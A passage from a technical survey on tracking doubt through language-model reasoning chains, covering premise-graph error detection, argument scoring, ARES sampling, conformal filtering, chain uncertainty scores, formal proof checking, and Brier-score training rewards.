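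An objection can challenge either a claim or an inference. "The reporter visited the wrong plant" gives a reason to doubt A, while "The supplier has three months of stock" is compatible with A but weakens the step from A to C. A map also shows when claims share a source. In the earlier example, the claims about the missing part and the shortage of drivers both rest on one news report.

Premise links also help with another of Harman's objections. Feldman reports that Harman rejected updating by probabilities because it leads to a "combinatorial explosion" in the number of probabilities a person would need. Twenty yes-or-no claims have 1,048,576 possible combinations. But if each claim has at most two direct premises, and earlier claims matter to it only through those premises, it needs at most four probabilities, for a total of at most 80. *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning*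 (2026) uses the same property of graphs without circular links to build a probabilistic model of the answers at each step.

### Extracting the links from a written solution

Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, tested whether language models can add these links to ordinary written solutions. Their method, PARC, works as follows:

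1. For each step, a model lists the earlier steps that it relies on. These should be enough to check the step, with none to spare.
2. The model checks the step by itself for mathematical errors.
3. The model checks whether the step follows logically from its premises, without seeing the rest of the solution.
4. A program goes through the graph. If a step passed both checks but relies on a wrong premise, the program marks it as an inherited error.

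Suppose a solution says that 12 boxes of 8 pens contain 86 pens, that half of them, 43, are blue, and that the shop is open for 10 days in a fortnight. The first step is a native error (the product is 96), the second is an inherited error, and the third is fine. Earlier work usually discarded everything after the first mistake, so it would have discarded the third step too.

To test the method, Mukherjee and colleagues built a dataset called PERL. Llama-3.1-8B wrote solutions to problems from GSM8K, MATH and two other mathematics collections. The researchers sampled 50 solutions with right answers and 50 with wrong ones, apparently for each collection. They also had GPT-4o insert errors into correct solutions and adjust the later steps to match. o1-preview then labelled the premises and errors. Two of the researchers checked 71 samples by hand and found problems with the premises in 4 and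 with the error labels in 5.

Across the four collections, Llama 3.1 70B found 96% to 98% of the labelled premises, GPT-4o found 90% to 94%, and Qwen 2.5 32B found 89% to 95%, while the smaller Qwen 2.5 7B found only 60% to 73%. Asking about every pair of steps separately took many more queries and generally lowered precision, partly because the models counted indirect premises as direct ones.

A recall of 90% is less reassuring for a long argument, because a model that independently misses each link 10% of the time has only a 35% chance of finding all ten links behind a conclusion. Llama 70B also listed unnecessary premises, which made up 19% to 30% of its lists. Mukherjee and colleagues consider these harmless because the step can still be checked. But they can do some harm when tracking support, because doubt about an unnecessary premise would spread to a conclusion that doesn't depend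 on it.

The table shows how often two models labelled steps correctly in GSM8K solutions with wrong answers, in percent. In the rows marked "premises", the models used links they had extracted themselves.

| Model and method | Correct steps | Native errors | Inherited errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, whole solution so far | 96.8 | 60.9 | 12.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, premises | 88.8 | 75.3 | 57.5 |
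| GPT-4o, whole solution so far | 95.8 | 48.2 | 13.2 |
| GPT-4o, premises | 94.2 | 55.1 | 44.9 |

The biggest gain is in inherited errors, which the models almost never identified from the whole solution. Removing irrelevant text can't explain all of this gain, because the two methods also classify errors differently. In the comparison method, the model chose among all the error types in a single query, whereas PARC uses separate queries and a program that identifies inherited errors. The experiment doesn't show how much each change contributed.

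Mukherjee and colleagues report an overall accuracy gain of 6 to 16 percentage points. Individual results ranged from a 5-point loss for Llama 3.1 8B on MATH to a 17-point gain for Qwen 2.5 72B on GSM8K. Llama 3.1 8B raised many false alarms, and its accuracy on GSM8K solutions with right answers fell from 92% to 65%. The graph probably made this worse, because when a model wrongly flags an early step, the program marks every sound step that relies on it as an inherited error.

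Better premises would have helped only a little. When the researchers supplied the labelled premises instead of the extracted ones, accuracy changed by less than 4 points for the three large models they tested. The checks were weaker than the premise extraction, and they were less accurate on solutions with real mistakes than on those with inserted ones. With extracted premises, Llama 70B labelled 86% of steps correctly in GSM8K solutions with inserted errors, compared with 75% in solutions that Llama 8B had got wrong on its own.

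PARC's definitions suit proofs, where a conclusion usually needs its premises jointly, but they fit converging evidence badly. If two newspapers independently report the closure, neither report is strictly necessary, and if one proves false, the conclusion may still be well supported. Under PARC's definitions, that conclusion would still count as an inherited error.

Other researchers treat inherited errors differently. *AudioProcessBench* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning about sound recordings, counts a step that inherits an error as wrong only if it uses the error to advance the argument. If a model reports a dog bark that isn't in the recording, repeating the claim later is not a further error, but choosing an answer because of it is. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026) requires evidence that a later claim depends on a confirmed error, and repetition alone is not enough.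 In its example, models solving graph-colouring puzzles invent connections and then reason coherently from the wrong graph. The fix there is to correct the input, because the reasoning rules are sound.

### Confidence on the links, and graphs for people to read

PARC labels steps as right or wrong, so like a truth maintenance system it can't represent a premise as 80% likely. Some newer systems use numbers instead. In *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) have a model solve a problem five times and turn each solution into a graph. Each link gets a weight that combines the model's confidence in the link (70%) with the share of words the two steps have in common (30%). The system adds up a link's weights across the five graphs, divides by five, and drops the link if the result is below 0.3. It then writes a new solution from the combined graph.

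A link that appears in only one solution can score at most 0.2, so the system always drops it, even if that solution contained the only sound argument. The confidence measures only whether one step uses another, not how strongly the other step supports it. If "the plant is closed, so the part will run out" appeared in all five solutions with full confidence, the link would score at least 0.7 and stay in the graph, however weak the inference was.

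Ling and colleagues report that their method was more accurate than most competing methods on logic and mathematics benchmarks. They also found that telling models the correct answer hardly helped them find faulty steps. The difference was not significant in 11 of 12 comparisons across four models.

*Multi-chain Graph Refinement and Selection for Reliable Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) instead scores the steps, merging similar ones from several chains and estimating each one's probability of success. *Beyond Answer Voting* (2026) lines up graphs from several attempts to find the point where they disagree, then has a model check that point using only the original problem. Its instructions forbid the model that extracts the graph from correcting any mistakes, which is sensible because corrections would hide the errors the graph is meant to reveal.

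People can also inspect the graph themselves. Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026), in *When the Chain Breaks*, asked nine experienced users to find the errors in a chain of thought. Several couldn't trace premises to conclusions when the reasoning branched or corrected itself. The researchers then built ReasonDiag, which extracts premises with PARC's method, checks factual claims by web search, and translates inferences into formulas for a logic solver. It displays the links so that users can trace an error backward or forward through the reasoning.

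In one example, a reasoning chain wrongly gives 1992 as the launch year of the Hubble Space Telescope and subtracts it from 2025. The subtraction is correct, but the result inherits the error in the date, so checking the arithmetic would not catch it. In interviews, 16 participants found ReasonDiag helpful for locating errors and their causes. But ReasonDiag also labels a claim a factual error when its sources conflict or it finds no sources, and leaves the user to decide. The label therefore covers both false claims and claims that merely lack support.

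### Scoring arguments for and against a claim

Quantitative argumentation frameworks give each argument a base score from 0 to 1 for its strength taken alone. A formula then combines that score with the strengths of the argument's supporters and attackers, if it has any, to give a final strength. *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2024) uses such frameworks to judge whether claims are true. A language model writes an argument for the claim and one against it, and in a deeper version also writes arguments for and against each of those. The model then gives each argument a base score. The claim starts either at a neutral 0.5 or at the model's confidence in it, and counts as true if its final strength is above 0.5.

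The formula comes from an algorithm called DF-QuAD, which Rago, Toni and colleagues (2016), in *Discontinuity-free decision support with quantitative argumentation debates*, designed for comparing the options in a decision. Rago, Čyras and Toni, in *Adapting the DF-QuAD Algorithm to Bipolar Argumentation*, restate it. The combined strength s of supporters with strengths v₁, v₂ and so on is:

s = 1 − (1 − v₁) × (1 − v₂) × …

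The combined strength a of the attackers follows the same rule, and either is 0 if there are none. For a claim with base score b:

strength = b + (1 − b) × (s − a), if s is at least a

strength = b − b × (a − s), if a is greater than s

A claim with a base score of 0.5 and one supporter of strength 0.8 receives a strength of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9, which is higher than its supporter's. These strengths are not probabilities, because the formula gives 0.9 whether the supporter proves the claim or barely bears on it. The higher value is not itself the problem, since a claim can be more probable than its only stated premise if it might be true for other reasons. A probability of 0.9 would be correct if the supporter guaranteed the claim and the claim had an even chance of being true when the supporter was false.

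The difference grows along a chain. With the delivery figures as base scores (0.8 for the closed plant, 0.75 for the missing part and 0.9 for the late delivery) and each claim supporting the next, the missing part would get 0.95 and the late delivery 0.995. The probability of the late delivery is 0.62. The formula treats each base score as a separate reason to accept the claim, so a longer chain of supporters can only raise the conclusion's score.

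Shared sources cause a similar problem. Two newspaper reports, each with strength 0.8, raise a neutral claim to 0.98, even if one newspaper copied the other. Freedman and colleagues use tree-shaped frameworks, in which every argument has exactly one path to the claim. A premise that supports two arguments therefore has to appear twice, as if it were two premises.

The experiments tested seven main models on three sets of 500 claims, half of them true, and the larger GPT-4o on the medical set. The table gives two models' accuracy, in percent, with one argument on each side.

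| Model and claims | Chain of thought | Model's confidence alone | Arguments, neutral start | Arguments, starting from the model's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, common misconceptions | 79 | 79 | 74 | 81 |
| GPT-4o mini, multi-step questions | 75 | 74 | 66 | 74 |
| GPT-4o mini, medicine | 72 | 71 | 62 | 71 |
| GPT-4o, medicine | 85 | 82 | 74 | 83 |

Overall, the method was about as accurate as a chain of thought. In these rows, the arguments raised accuracy by at most two points over the model's initial confidence alone, and removing that confidence lowered accuracy by 7 to 9 points. So most of the useful information was in the initial confidence, a single number with no recorded reasons. Mixtral gained more from the arguments on the misconceptions, where its accuracy rose from 77% to 81%. A second layer of arguments made little difference overall.

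The method's main advantage is that a person can dispute a particular argument and know which way the result will move. Raising the base score of an argument for the claim never lowers the claim's strength, and raising the score of an argument against it never increases that strength. In one case, a user noticed a fallacy in the attacking argument and cut its score from 0.9 to 0.5, which correctly changed the verdict from false to true. A written chain of thought doesn't guarantee this. However, the method's guarantee covers only the calculation from the scores, not how the model arrived at them.

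Later work changes where the scores come from. *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification Methods in Argumentative Large Language Models* (2025) compares ways of measuring a model's confidence in each argument, and *MArgE* (2025) combines arguments from several models. *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (2026) trains models to write the arguments and assign the base scores.

The most relevant change for chains is in *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (2026), where one version of the system scores an argument's validity separately from the validity of its link to the claim. A single base score combines doubt about whether the plant is closed with doubt about whether a closure leads to a shortage, and two scores would keep them separate.

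### Premises that never reach the map

All the systems that extract graphs work from the text the model wrote, which may leave out what influenced the answer. *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning* therefore treats its graph as something the model produced, not as a representation of its hidden reasoning. If the written reasoning is a rationalisation, its graph can be complete and correctly linked and still show nothing about why the model gave its answer.

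Most of the tests also use mathematics or logic puzzles, where a few earlier steps usually settle whether the next one is right. Chen and colleagues point out that PARC can't handle reasoning that needs specialist knowledge or common sense. Much of the support for such reasoning comes from unstated background assumptions.

Even in puzzles with explicit rules, extraction misses some premises. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a manual check of 200 extracted inferences, of which 151 were entirely correct. Most of the faulty ones lacked a premise, and invented links were less common. PARC's recall can't measure how often a premise is missing from the text, because PARC looks for premises only among the steps the model wrote.

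In the delivery example, the step from the closed plant to the missing part assumes that no other plant makes the part. If the model never wrote down this assumption, news of a second plant would undermine the forecast, but the map would have no link from that news to the step it affects.

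## Checking steps while carrying doubt forward

PARC, the premise-extraction method described above, passes along only a verdict of right or wrong. *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (You, Xue and colleagues, 2025) introduces ARES (Autoregressive Reasoning Entailment Stability), which passes along a probability instead. ARES checks each step against only those earlier claims that have themselves held up, so it uses a claim that is probably sound in some of its checks and leaves it out of others.

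### Why a checker that reads everything can be misled

In one example, a solution miscopies the fraction 2/5 from the question as 3/5. It then makes an algebra error, writing 5x = 9x − 20 instead of 5x = 9x − 21, and concludes that x = 5. The conclusion is an inherited error. It follows correctly from the wrong equation just above it, so a model that reads the whole solution at once may accept it.

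A checker can make this mistake even after it has found the original error. You et al. built puzzles with rules for turning one symbol into another. In one chain, a step turned AZ into SG using a rule that was not in the puzzle, and the next step used a real rule to turn SG into C6. GPT-4o-mini, reading the whole chain, rejected the made-up rule but accepted the step that depended on it.

If the checker is certain that a step is wrong, hiding that step from later checks solves the problem. Without SG, the rule that leads to C6 can't be applied. A claim that is only probably true, such as "the plant is closed", is harder to handle, because later checks won't see the doubt if the claim stays in view and will lose good evidence if it is removed.

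### The ARES algorithm

ARES keeps such a claim in some runs and drops it in others. It starts from base claims, such as the facts given in a question, each with a probability that comes from outside the method. It also needs an entailment model, which takes some premises and a claim and returns the probability that the premises support the claim. For example, given that Sarah put on her running shoes and stretched by the sidewalk at sunset, the model might return 0.85 for the claim that she is going for an evening run. In most of the experiments, the entailment model was a prompted language model.

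The algorithm works as follows:

1. Draw at random which base claims hold in this run. A claim with probability 0.8 holds in about four runs out of five.
2. Give the entailment model the claims kept so far and the next step, and record the probability it returns.
3. Keep the step with that probability. Otherwise drop it, so that later steps can't rely on it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 to the end of the chain.
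5. Do all of this N times, and average the probabilities recorded for each step.

In step 1, let αᵢ be 1 if base claim i is kept and 0 if it is dropped. With pᵢ as the claim's probability, the chance of drawing a particular selection is the product, over all base claims, of:

pᵢ^αᵢ × (1 − pᵢ)^(1 − αᵢ)

The published equation has αᵢ as the second exponent too, which must be a misprint. For a claim with probability 0.8, the printed version would give 0.16 for keeping the claim and 1 for dropping it. The paper's pseudocode draws the claims correctly.

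Sampling is necessary because the number of possible selections grows exponentially. With five base claims, the tenth derived step has 14 claims before it, and so 16,384 combinations of kept and dropped claims. You and colleagues prove that for a chain of m derived steps, all m averages are within ε of their exact values with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that:

N ≥ ln(2m/δ) / (2ε²)

For ten steps, an error of at most 0.1 and a 0.05 chance of failure, the number of runs needed is ln(400) / 0.02, or 300. Doubling the length of the chain adds only about 35 runs, but halving the permitted error quadruples the number of runs.

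### ARES on the delivery example

Suppose base claim A, that the plant is closed, has probability 0.8. The entailment model assigns claim C, that the part is missing, a probability of 0.75 if A is present and 0 if not. It assigns claim D, that the delivery is late, a probability of 0.9 if C is present and 0 if not.

In 300 runs, about 240 keep A, so C scores 240 × 0.75 / 300 = 0.6. About 180 keep C, so D scores 180 × 0.9 / 300 = 0.54. Chance variation would typically move D's score by 0.02 or 0.03.

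The 0.54 matches the chain-rule probability of the whole route. The probability of a late delivery was higher, at 0.62, because the delivery can also be late when the part is in stock. ARES leaves out those cases because an entailment score of 0 means only that the remaining premises do not support the claim. You et al. illustrate this with "Sarah lives in Philadelphia", which doesn't follow from her running shoes but may well be true.

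Changing that 0 to 0.2 would produce 0.62, but the entailment model would then have to treat a dropped claim as false, whereas ARES only removes it from the text. A low ARES score is therefore a reason to distrust the argument. Someone who wants a forecast still has to estimate how likely the conclusion is if the argument fails.

ARES handles shared premises well. In the earlier example where the closed plant also leads to a shortage of drivers, each run draws only once whether the plant is closed, so both routes fail together. If the entailment model combines the two routes properly, the result is the correct 0.72, whereas the argument-scoring formula in the previous section would count the news report twice. But ARES draws the base claims independently, so if two newspaper reports are base claims and one copied the other, it treats them as separate evidence unless someone has already merged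 them.

### Where ARES helps

You and colleagues measured performance by macro-F1, which balances missed errors against false alarms and gives equal weight to sound and unsound steps. They removed one rule from each of their symbol puzzles, so every step from that point on was unsound. On long chains from these puzzles, ARES with GPT-4o-mini reached 90.3%, 27.6 points above the best alternative. The table shows macro-F1 in percent for puzzles of increasing length, using a version of ARES that always keeps the base claims.

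| Length setting | ARES | Judge reading the whole chain | Each step checked against all earlier ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 87.3 | 80.3 | 67.3 |
| 10 | 93.6 | 75.0 | 53.8 |
| 20 | 97.8 | 58.6 | 44.0 |
| 30 | 97.1 | 48.2 | 38.7 |
| 50 | 89.0 | 38.5 | 34.0 |

On the longest puzzles, a checker that accepted every step would score about 34%, so the two alternatives had become almost useless. Most of the stronger methods did about equally well when the inserted errors did not affect later steps, so the advantage of ARES comes from handling inherited errors, as it was designed to do.

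Results are mixed on more natural reasoning. On PRMBench, which consists largely of mathematical solutions with altered steps, ARES with Qwen3-4B scored 63.6%, while the same model judging the whole chain scored 67.5%. With GPT-4o-mini, the two methods scored about the same, at 64.0% and 64.3%. On DeltaBench, which has very long model-written chains, ARES with GPT-4o-mini scored 70.8%, far above the 38.1% from judging the whole chain but only slightly above the 69.9% from checking each step against everything before it. Across four benchmarks and two models, ARES came first in four of the eight comparisons.

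You et al. suggest that natural datasets contain few inherited errors and do not always label them. That would hide an advantage of ARES, but it could also mean that the problem ARES solves is less common in practice than in the puzzles.

The method takes less computation than 300 full runs would. Many runs keep the same claims, so the system can reuse earlier answers from the entailment model, and it needed only 3% to 31% of the theoretical number of queries. Allowing an error of 0.4, which takes 17 runs for ten steps, barely changed the results on the puzzles and lowered the PRMBench score by about 4 points.

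### What the guarantee leaves out

The theorem covers only the error from using a limited number of runs. If the entailment model gives 0.95 to an invalid inference every time, more runs will bring the average closer to the wrong number. Qwen3-4B often accepted whatever step came next, which is probably why ARES helped it less.

The experiments also did little to test how the method handles degrees of doubt. They gave every base claim the same probability, 0.95, so they do not show what happens when one weak report sits among many strong ones. In the graded mode, the entailment model assigned each step one of seven labels, and the system converted "very likely" to 1.0. If twenty steps each had a 0.95 chance of holding and were all labeled "very likely", the conclusion would still score 1.0, although the chance that all twenty hold is 0.36.

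Step scores could also come from a model's internal computation. Earlier work found planted arithmetic errors with a simple classifier on the activations, but natural errors seem harder to detect. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) looked for errors in steps that Llama 3.1 8B had written itself. Simple classifiers using a step's average activation did little better than guessing, with AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.56.

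Their own method replaces parts of the network with components that are easier to interpret. For each step, it draws a graph of which internal features influenced which, and a classifier uses the graph's structure to predict whether the step is correct. The AUROC was 0.92 on synthetic arithmetic, 0.76 on logical expressions and 0.70 on the word problems of GSM8K. The patterns that indicated errors were largely specific to each kind of task. Catching 95% of the wrong steps would also mean flagging 37% of the correct ones in arithmetic and 80% in the word problems.

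Zhao and colleagues regard the method as a research tool that takes too much computation for routine checking. Like a line-by-line checker, it may also miss a wrong number carried over from an earlier line. In the synthetic tasks, a program decided whether each line, such as 15 + 7 = 22, was right in itself. A correct sum that used a wrong number from an earlier line would presumably leave no trace of a faulty computation.

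### Keeping only the part that holds together

A system can also use conformal prediction, a statistical technique, to remove the doubtful parts of an argument and offer a guarantee about the rest. The technique sets a cut-off using past cases with known answers, and the guarantee holds as long as new cases come from the same source.

An early filter by Mohri and Hashimoto, described in *Conformal Policy Control* (2026), evaluated each claim separately and removed those with low confidence. This works for a list of facts, but in an argument it can remove a step that later steps depend on. *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (2026) gives the example of a proof that the square root of 2 is irrational, where the claim that p² is even belongs only if the earlier claim that p² = 2q² is still present.

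Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality*, therefore require every remaining claim to follow from the claims before it, the question and accepted facts. Their system works in five steps:

1. A model splits a solution into claims and lists the earlier claims that each one needs.
2. Each claim receives a risk score. The model writes five other solutions to the same problem, and a claim that rarely appears in them counts as risky.
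3. For any given cut-off, the system removes the claims above it, and then removes every claim that has lost one of its premises.
4. On solutions that people have marked, the system finds the cut-off at which the remaining part first contains an error.
5. It chooses one cut-off that is strict enough for the promised share of solutions, and applies it to new ones.

Suppose there are 49 marked solutions, each containing an error, and the promised share is 90%. The system ranks the solutions by the cut-off at which an error first gets in, then sets its own cut-off just below the fifth lowest. A new solution from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 50 places in the ranking, so it has a 5 in 50 chance of being among the lowest five, where an error could get through.

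In general, with n marked solutions and a permitted error rate α:

1 − α ≤ P(everything kept is correct and has its premises) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1)

The lower bound requires only that the marked and new solutions are exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. Poor premise links can make the filter remove more than necessary, but they do not invalidate the lower bound if people mark the remaining arguments directly. The upper bound also requires good links and an error in every original solution.

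The 90% applies to the remaining argument as a whole, which avoids the problem of the preface paradox. However, a stricter guarantee means a shorter argument.

On competition mathematics, Rubin-Toles and colleagues reached 90% while keeping close to 80% of the claims. When GPT filled in the gaps in the shortened arguments, its error rate fell from 28% to about 11%, compared with 17% when it started from the claims the older filter had kept.

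Another system, described in *Inference-Time Conformal Reasoning with Valid Factuality Control for Large Language Models* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), kept much less. It stops the reasoning as soon as the estimated risk crosses the cut-off, instead of trimming it afterwards. At a 90% guarantee, it kept 25% to 35% of the claims, depending on the dataset, and at 95% only 14% to 22%. In the paper's test on a set of general questions, the older trimming method kept 17% on average and often nothing, which still satisfies the guarantee because an empty argument contains no errors.

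The guarantee also holds only on average. A filter could be right 98% of the time on algebra and 70% on geometry and still meet its 90% guarantee on a suitable mix of the two. *Conformal Policy Control* describes later attempts to provide guarantees for separate groups of questions.

For the delivery forecast, someone would first need a collection of similar forecasts with known outcomes. The filter would then keep or remove "the plant is closed" without passing the 0.8 to later steps, which would need it if new evidence about the plant arrived.

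### Passing one number along

Simpler methods calculate a single uncertainty score for a whole chain or agent run. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (2026) lists several ways to combine scores from individual steps. For the delivery figures of 0.8, 0.75 and 0.9, these give results that range from 0.54 for the product to 0.9 for the last step alone, with 0.75 for the minimum and 0.82 for the average.

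The probability of the whole route is the product of the probabilities of its steps. Lin and colleagues point out that small errors in the step probabilities accumulate in that product.

Mao and Venkat (2026), in *Recurrent Confidence Chain*, use a running average. They first calculate a confidence qᵢ for each step from the probabilities of its tokens, leaving out tokens with little connection to the previous step. The confidence in the chain so far is then:

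pᵢ = δ × qᵢ + (1 − δ) × pᵢ₋₁

The weight δ lies between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.5, the delivery figures give 0.8, 0.775 and then 0.84, so confidence rises at the last step even though that step adds another chance of error. Early doubt also fades. If the first step has a confidence of 0.2 and the next ten each have 0.95, the final confidence is 0.949.

The method was still well calibrated in three of four tests on two small open models. On Chinese exam mathematics, for example, its calibration error with Qwen3-8B was 3.6%, compared with 10.1% for the best competing method. This suggests that the average fits the overall success rate on those questions fairly well. However, the formula can't preserve doubt about one early premise that everything else depends on.

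*UProp* (Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2025) adds up two kinds of uncertainty in an agent's decisions. One is how widely the next decision varies, given everything the agent has already done. The other is inherited uncertainty, which reflects how much the decision depends on earlier choices that could have gone differently.

Suppose an agent is equally likely to search for supplier X or supplier Y, and each search leads to a different, fixed next action. Before the search, the next action has one bit of uncertainty, the amount in a fair coin toss. All of that uncertainty is inherited from the search, because the action is certain once the agent has searched.

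An exact calculation would need samples from every possible history. UProp instead samples ten runs, with ten alternative decisions at each step, and compares the decision the agent took with the alternatives. If the decisions are nearly the same, little uncertainty carries over to later steps. UProp adds up both kinds of uncertainty over all the steps, corrects for length and averages over the runs.

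Duan and colleagues describe the uncorrected sum as the uncertainty of the whole run, but it counts inherited uncertainty twice. In the supplier example, the run contains one coin toss, which is one bit of uncertainty, but the sum is two bits, one for the search and one for the action. So the sum is better treated as a score for ranking runs than as a measure of how likely they are to succeed.

As a ranking score, it was slightly better than the alternatives. On tasks in a Linux system, the average AUROC over five models was 0.771, compared with 0.748 for the best competing method. On questions that require several facts, the AUROC was 0.628, compared with 0.593. Leaving out the inherited part lowered the AUROC on the Linux tasks by 4 to 7 points.

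The score measures how much an agent's decisions vary, which can differ from how well supported they are. If an agent reads the one news report and concludes in all ten runs that the plant is closed, that step passes no variation on to later steps, and the score leaves out any doubt about the newspaper.

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) train a system to learn the combination in *ChainUQ*. A small network reads the model's internal states for a single finished answer and produces an initial confidence score. A second component corrects this score using token probabilities and another model's verdicts on the individual steps. Across four question sets, the system's AUROC was on average 3.1% higher, in relative terms, than that of earlier methods. On the set used for training, the calibration error was 0.011 with the correction, compared with 0.020 for a standard method that ignores the steps.

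The same model judged the steps and graded the final answers, so part of the improvement may come from the model agreeing with its own judgments. Because the weights on the steps were learned, confidence in the answer may not fall when a necessary premise becomes less certain.

| Method | What it uses at each step | How it combines the steps | Where doubt can be lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARES | Entailment scores | Keeps or drops claims at random and averages over runs | The entailment model accepts a weak inference |
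| Recurrent Confidence Chain | Token probabilities | Running weighted average | Early doubt fades |
| UProp | Spread of sampled decisions | Adds new and inherited uncertainty | The agent makes the same mistake every time |
| ChainUQ | Internal states and a judge's verdicts | Learned | The judge misses an error |

Learned weights do not always help. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026) tested rules adapted from SAUP, an earlier method that gives more weight to steps where an agent seems to be drifting from its task. Weights from a trained statistical model beat equal weights in 7 of 15 comparisons, about what chance would produce. This is only weak evidence against SAUP itself, since the paper tested adaptations.

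Some of these methods are also impractical for people who use models through a commercial interface. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that SAUP and UProp need repeated sampling, token probabilities or labelled runs. A less demanding method adds the agent's confidence, with an explanation, to its record of past actions. The agent can read both at later steps, though Theron's experiments suggest that a model may respond to such a note without judging whether it is right.

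### Formal proof as the limiting case

In mathematics, a proof checker can remove doubt about the steps altogether. A proof checker, such as Lean, is a program that accepts a step only if it follows by fixed rules from axioms and results already proved. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* reports that OpenAI included a Lean version when it released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in October 2026. With such a proof, nobody has to estimate the reliability of each step and multiply the estimates together.

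Even after a computer has checked a proof, someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches what people meant. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force, Live Science reported. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a proof in November that needs no outside force, according to Terence Tao. These are different theorems, and a checker can accept both, so someone has to read the statements to know which question each one answers.

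Translation is a larger problem for arguments in ordinary language. *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References* (2026) converts people's written derivations into first-order logic and tests whether each step follows from the premises its writer cited. A step may fail because the translation or the list of premises is wrong, even if the person reasoned well. A derivation can also establish its final conclusion even if some steps don't follow from their cited premises.

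*VeryTrace* (2026) uses a program to recalculate the arithmetic in a reasoning chain and a language model to judge the deductions and assumptions stated in words. The language model would therefore have to judge the doubtful news report, and it can make mistakes.

Lean could check the delivery argument in the deductive form used earlier for Adams's bound. The conclusion follows from the three premises with certainty, but the premises remain as doubtful as before. Lean could also verify that the example's figures give 0.62. It couldn't verify that the newspaper is right four times out of five, or whether a second plant makes the same part.

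## Training models to carry doubt through their reasoning

The checkers in the previous section work on reasoning that a model has already written. Training could change the reasoning itself, so that a model marks a weak conclusion when it reaches it and treats anything built on that conclusion as uncertain too. The usual training method does little to encourage this.

### What a reward for correct answers teaches

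Training typically gives a reasoning model a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. An answer with a 5% chance of being right therefore gets an average reward of 0.05, while "I don't know" gets 0. This encourages the model to guess, and nothing in the reward penalizes sounding sure. In the delivery example, "the plant is closed" and "one report suggests the plant is closed" get the same reward if both chains of reasoning end in the right forecast.

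Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-7B this way on questions that require combining several facts. Accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0%, and the calibration error of the model's stated confidence fell from 0.53 to 0.37. A model with 63% accuracy would have the same error if it claimed to be about 100% sure every time, so the fall is not evidence that the model got better at judging its own certainty. Its stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than guessing (AUROC 0.50). On six other sets of questions, where accuracy hardly changed, the calibration error rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

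### Why the Brier score favours honesty

A proper scoring rule is a formula under which stating one's true probability gives the best expected score. The Brier score is the best-known example. It charges a penalty equal to the squared difference between the stated probability q and the outcome, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. If the true probability is p, the expected penalty is:

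p × (1 − q)² + (1 − p) × q² = (q − p)² + p × (1 − p)

The last term doesn't depend on q, so the penalty is smallest when q equals p. The late delivery has a probability of 0.62, so the average penalty is 0.236 for stating 0.62 and 0.314 for stating 0.9.

Many reasonable-looking rules lack this property. If the penalty were the absolute difference between q and the outcome, rather than its square, the average penalty would be 0.47 for stating 0.62 but only 0.38 for claiming certainty.

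Damani and colleagues combined the Brier score with the usual reward:

reward = correct − (q − correct)²

Here "correct" is 1 or 0. A model that states its true probability p of being correct scores p − p(1 − p) on average, or p². This is highest for the answer most likely to be right, so the model gains nothing by giving a worse answer to improve its calibration. It could gain by doing so under the Brier penalty alone, because a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0 has no penalty, while an honest answer at 0.6 has an average penalty of 0.24. The logarithmic score, another proper rule, has this problem even when added to the correctness reward, because its penalties have no upper limit. An honest answer at 50% would score about −0.19 on average, less than the 0 for a deliberate mistake.

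### Training with the combined reward

Damani and colleagues removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions so that the model would often lack evidence it needed. The table compares the combined reward with the alternatives. The "separate classifier" is a second model they trained to predict whether the first model's answers were right.

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | Calibration error, other sets | AUROC, other sets |
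|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness only, plus separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Correctness and Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

Most of the improvement came from the reward. When the researchers told the correctness-trained model to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence, its calibration error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. A model trained with the new reward but without this analysis had a calibration error of 0.09.

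The main weakness is transfer to unfamiliar questions, where the average error of 0.21 is better than 0.46 but still large. On those questions, the model often gave high confidence to several answers that could not all be right. In a second experiment, on mathematics, the combined reward lowered the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10, but the separate classifier ranked errors better (AUROC 0.78 against 0.67). A short warm-up on 500 uncertainty analyses closed that gap but lowered accuracy in other subjects from 50.9% to 43.8%.

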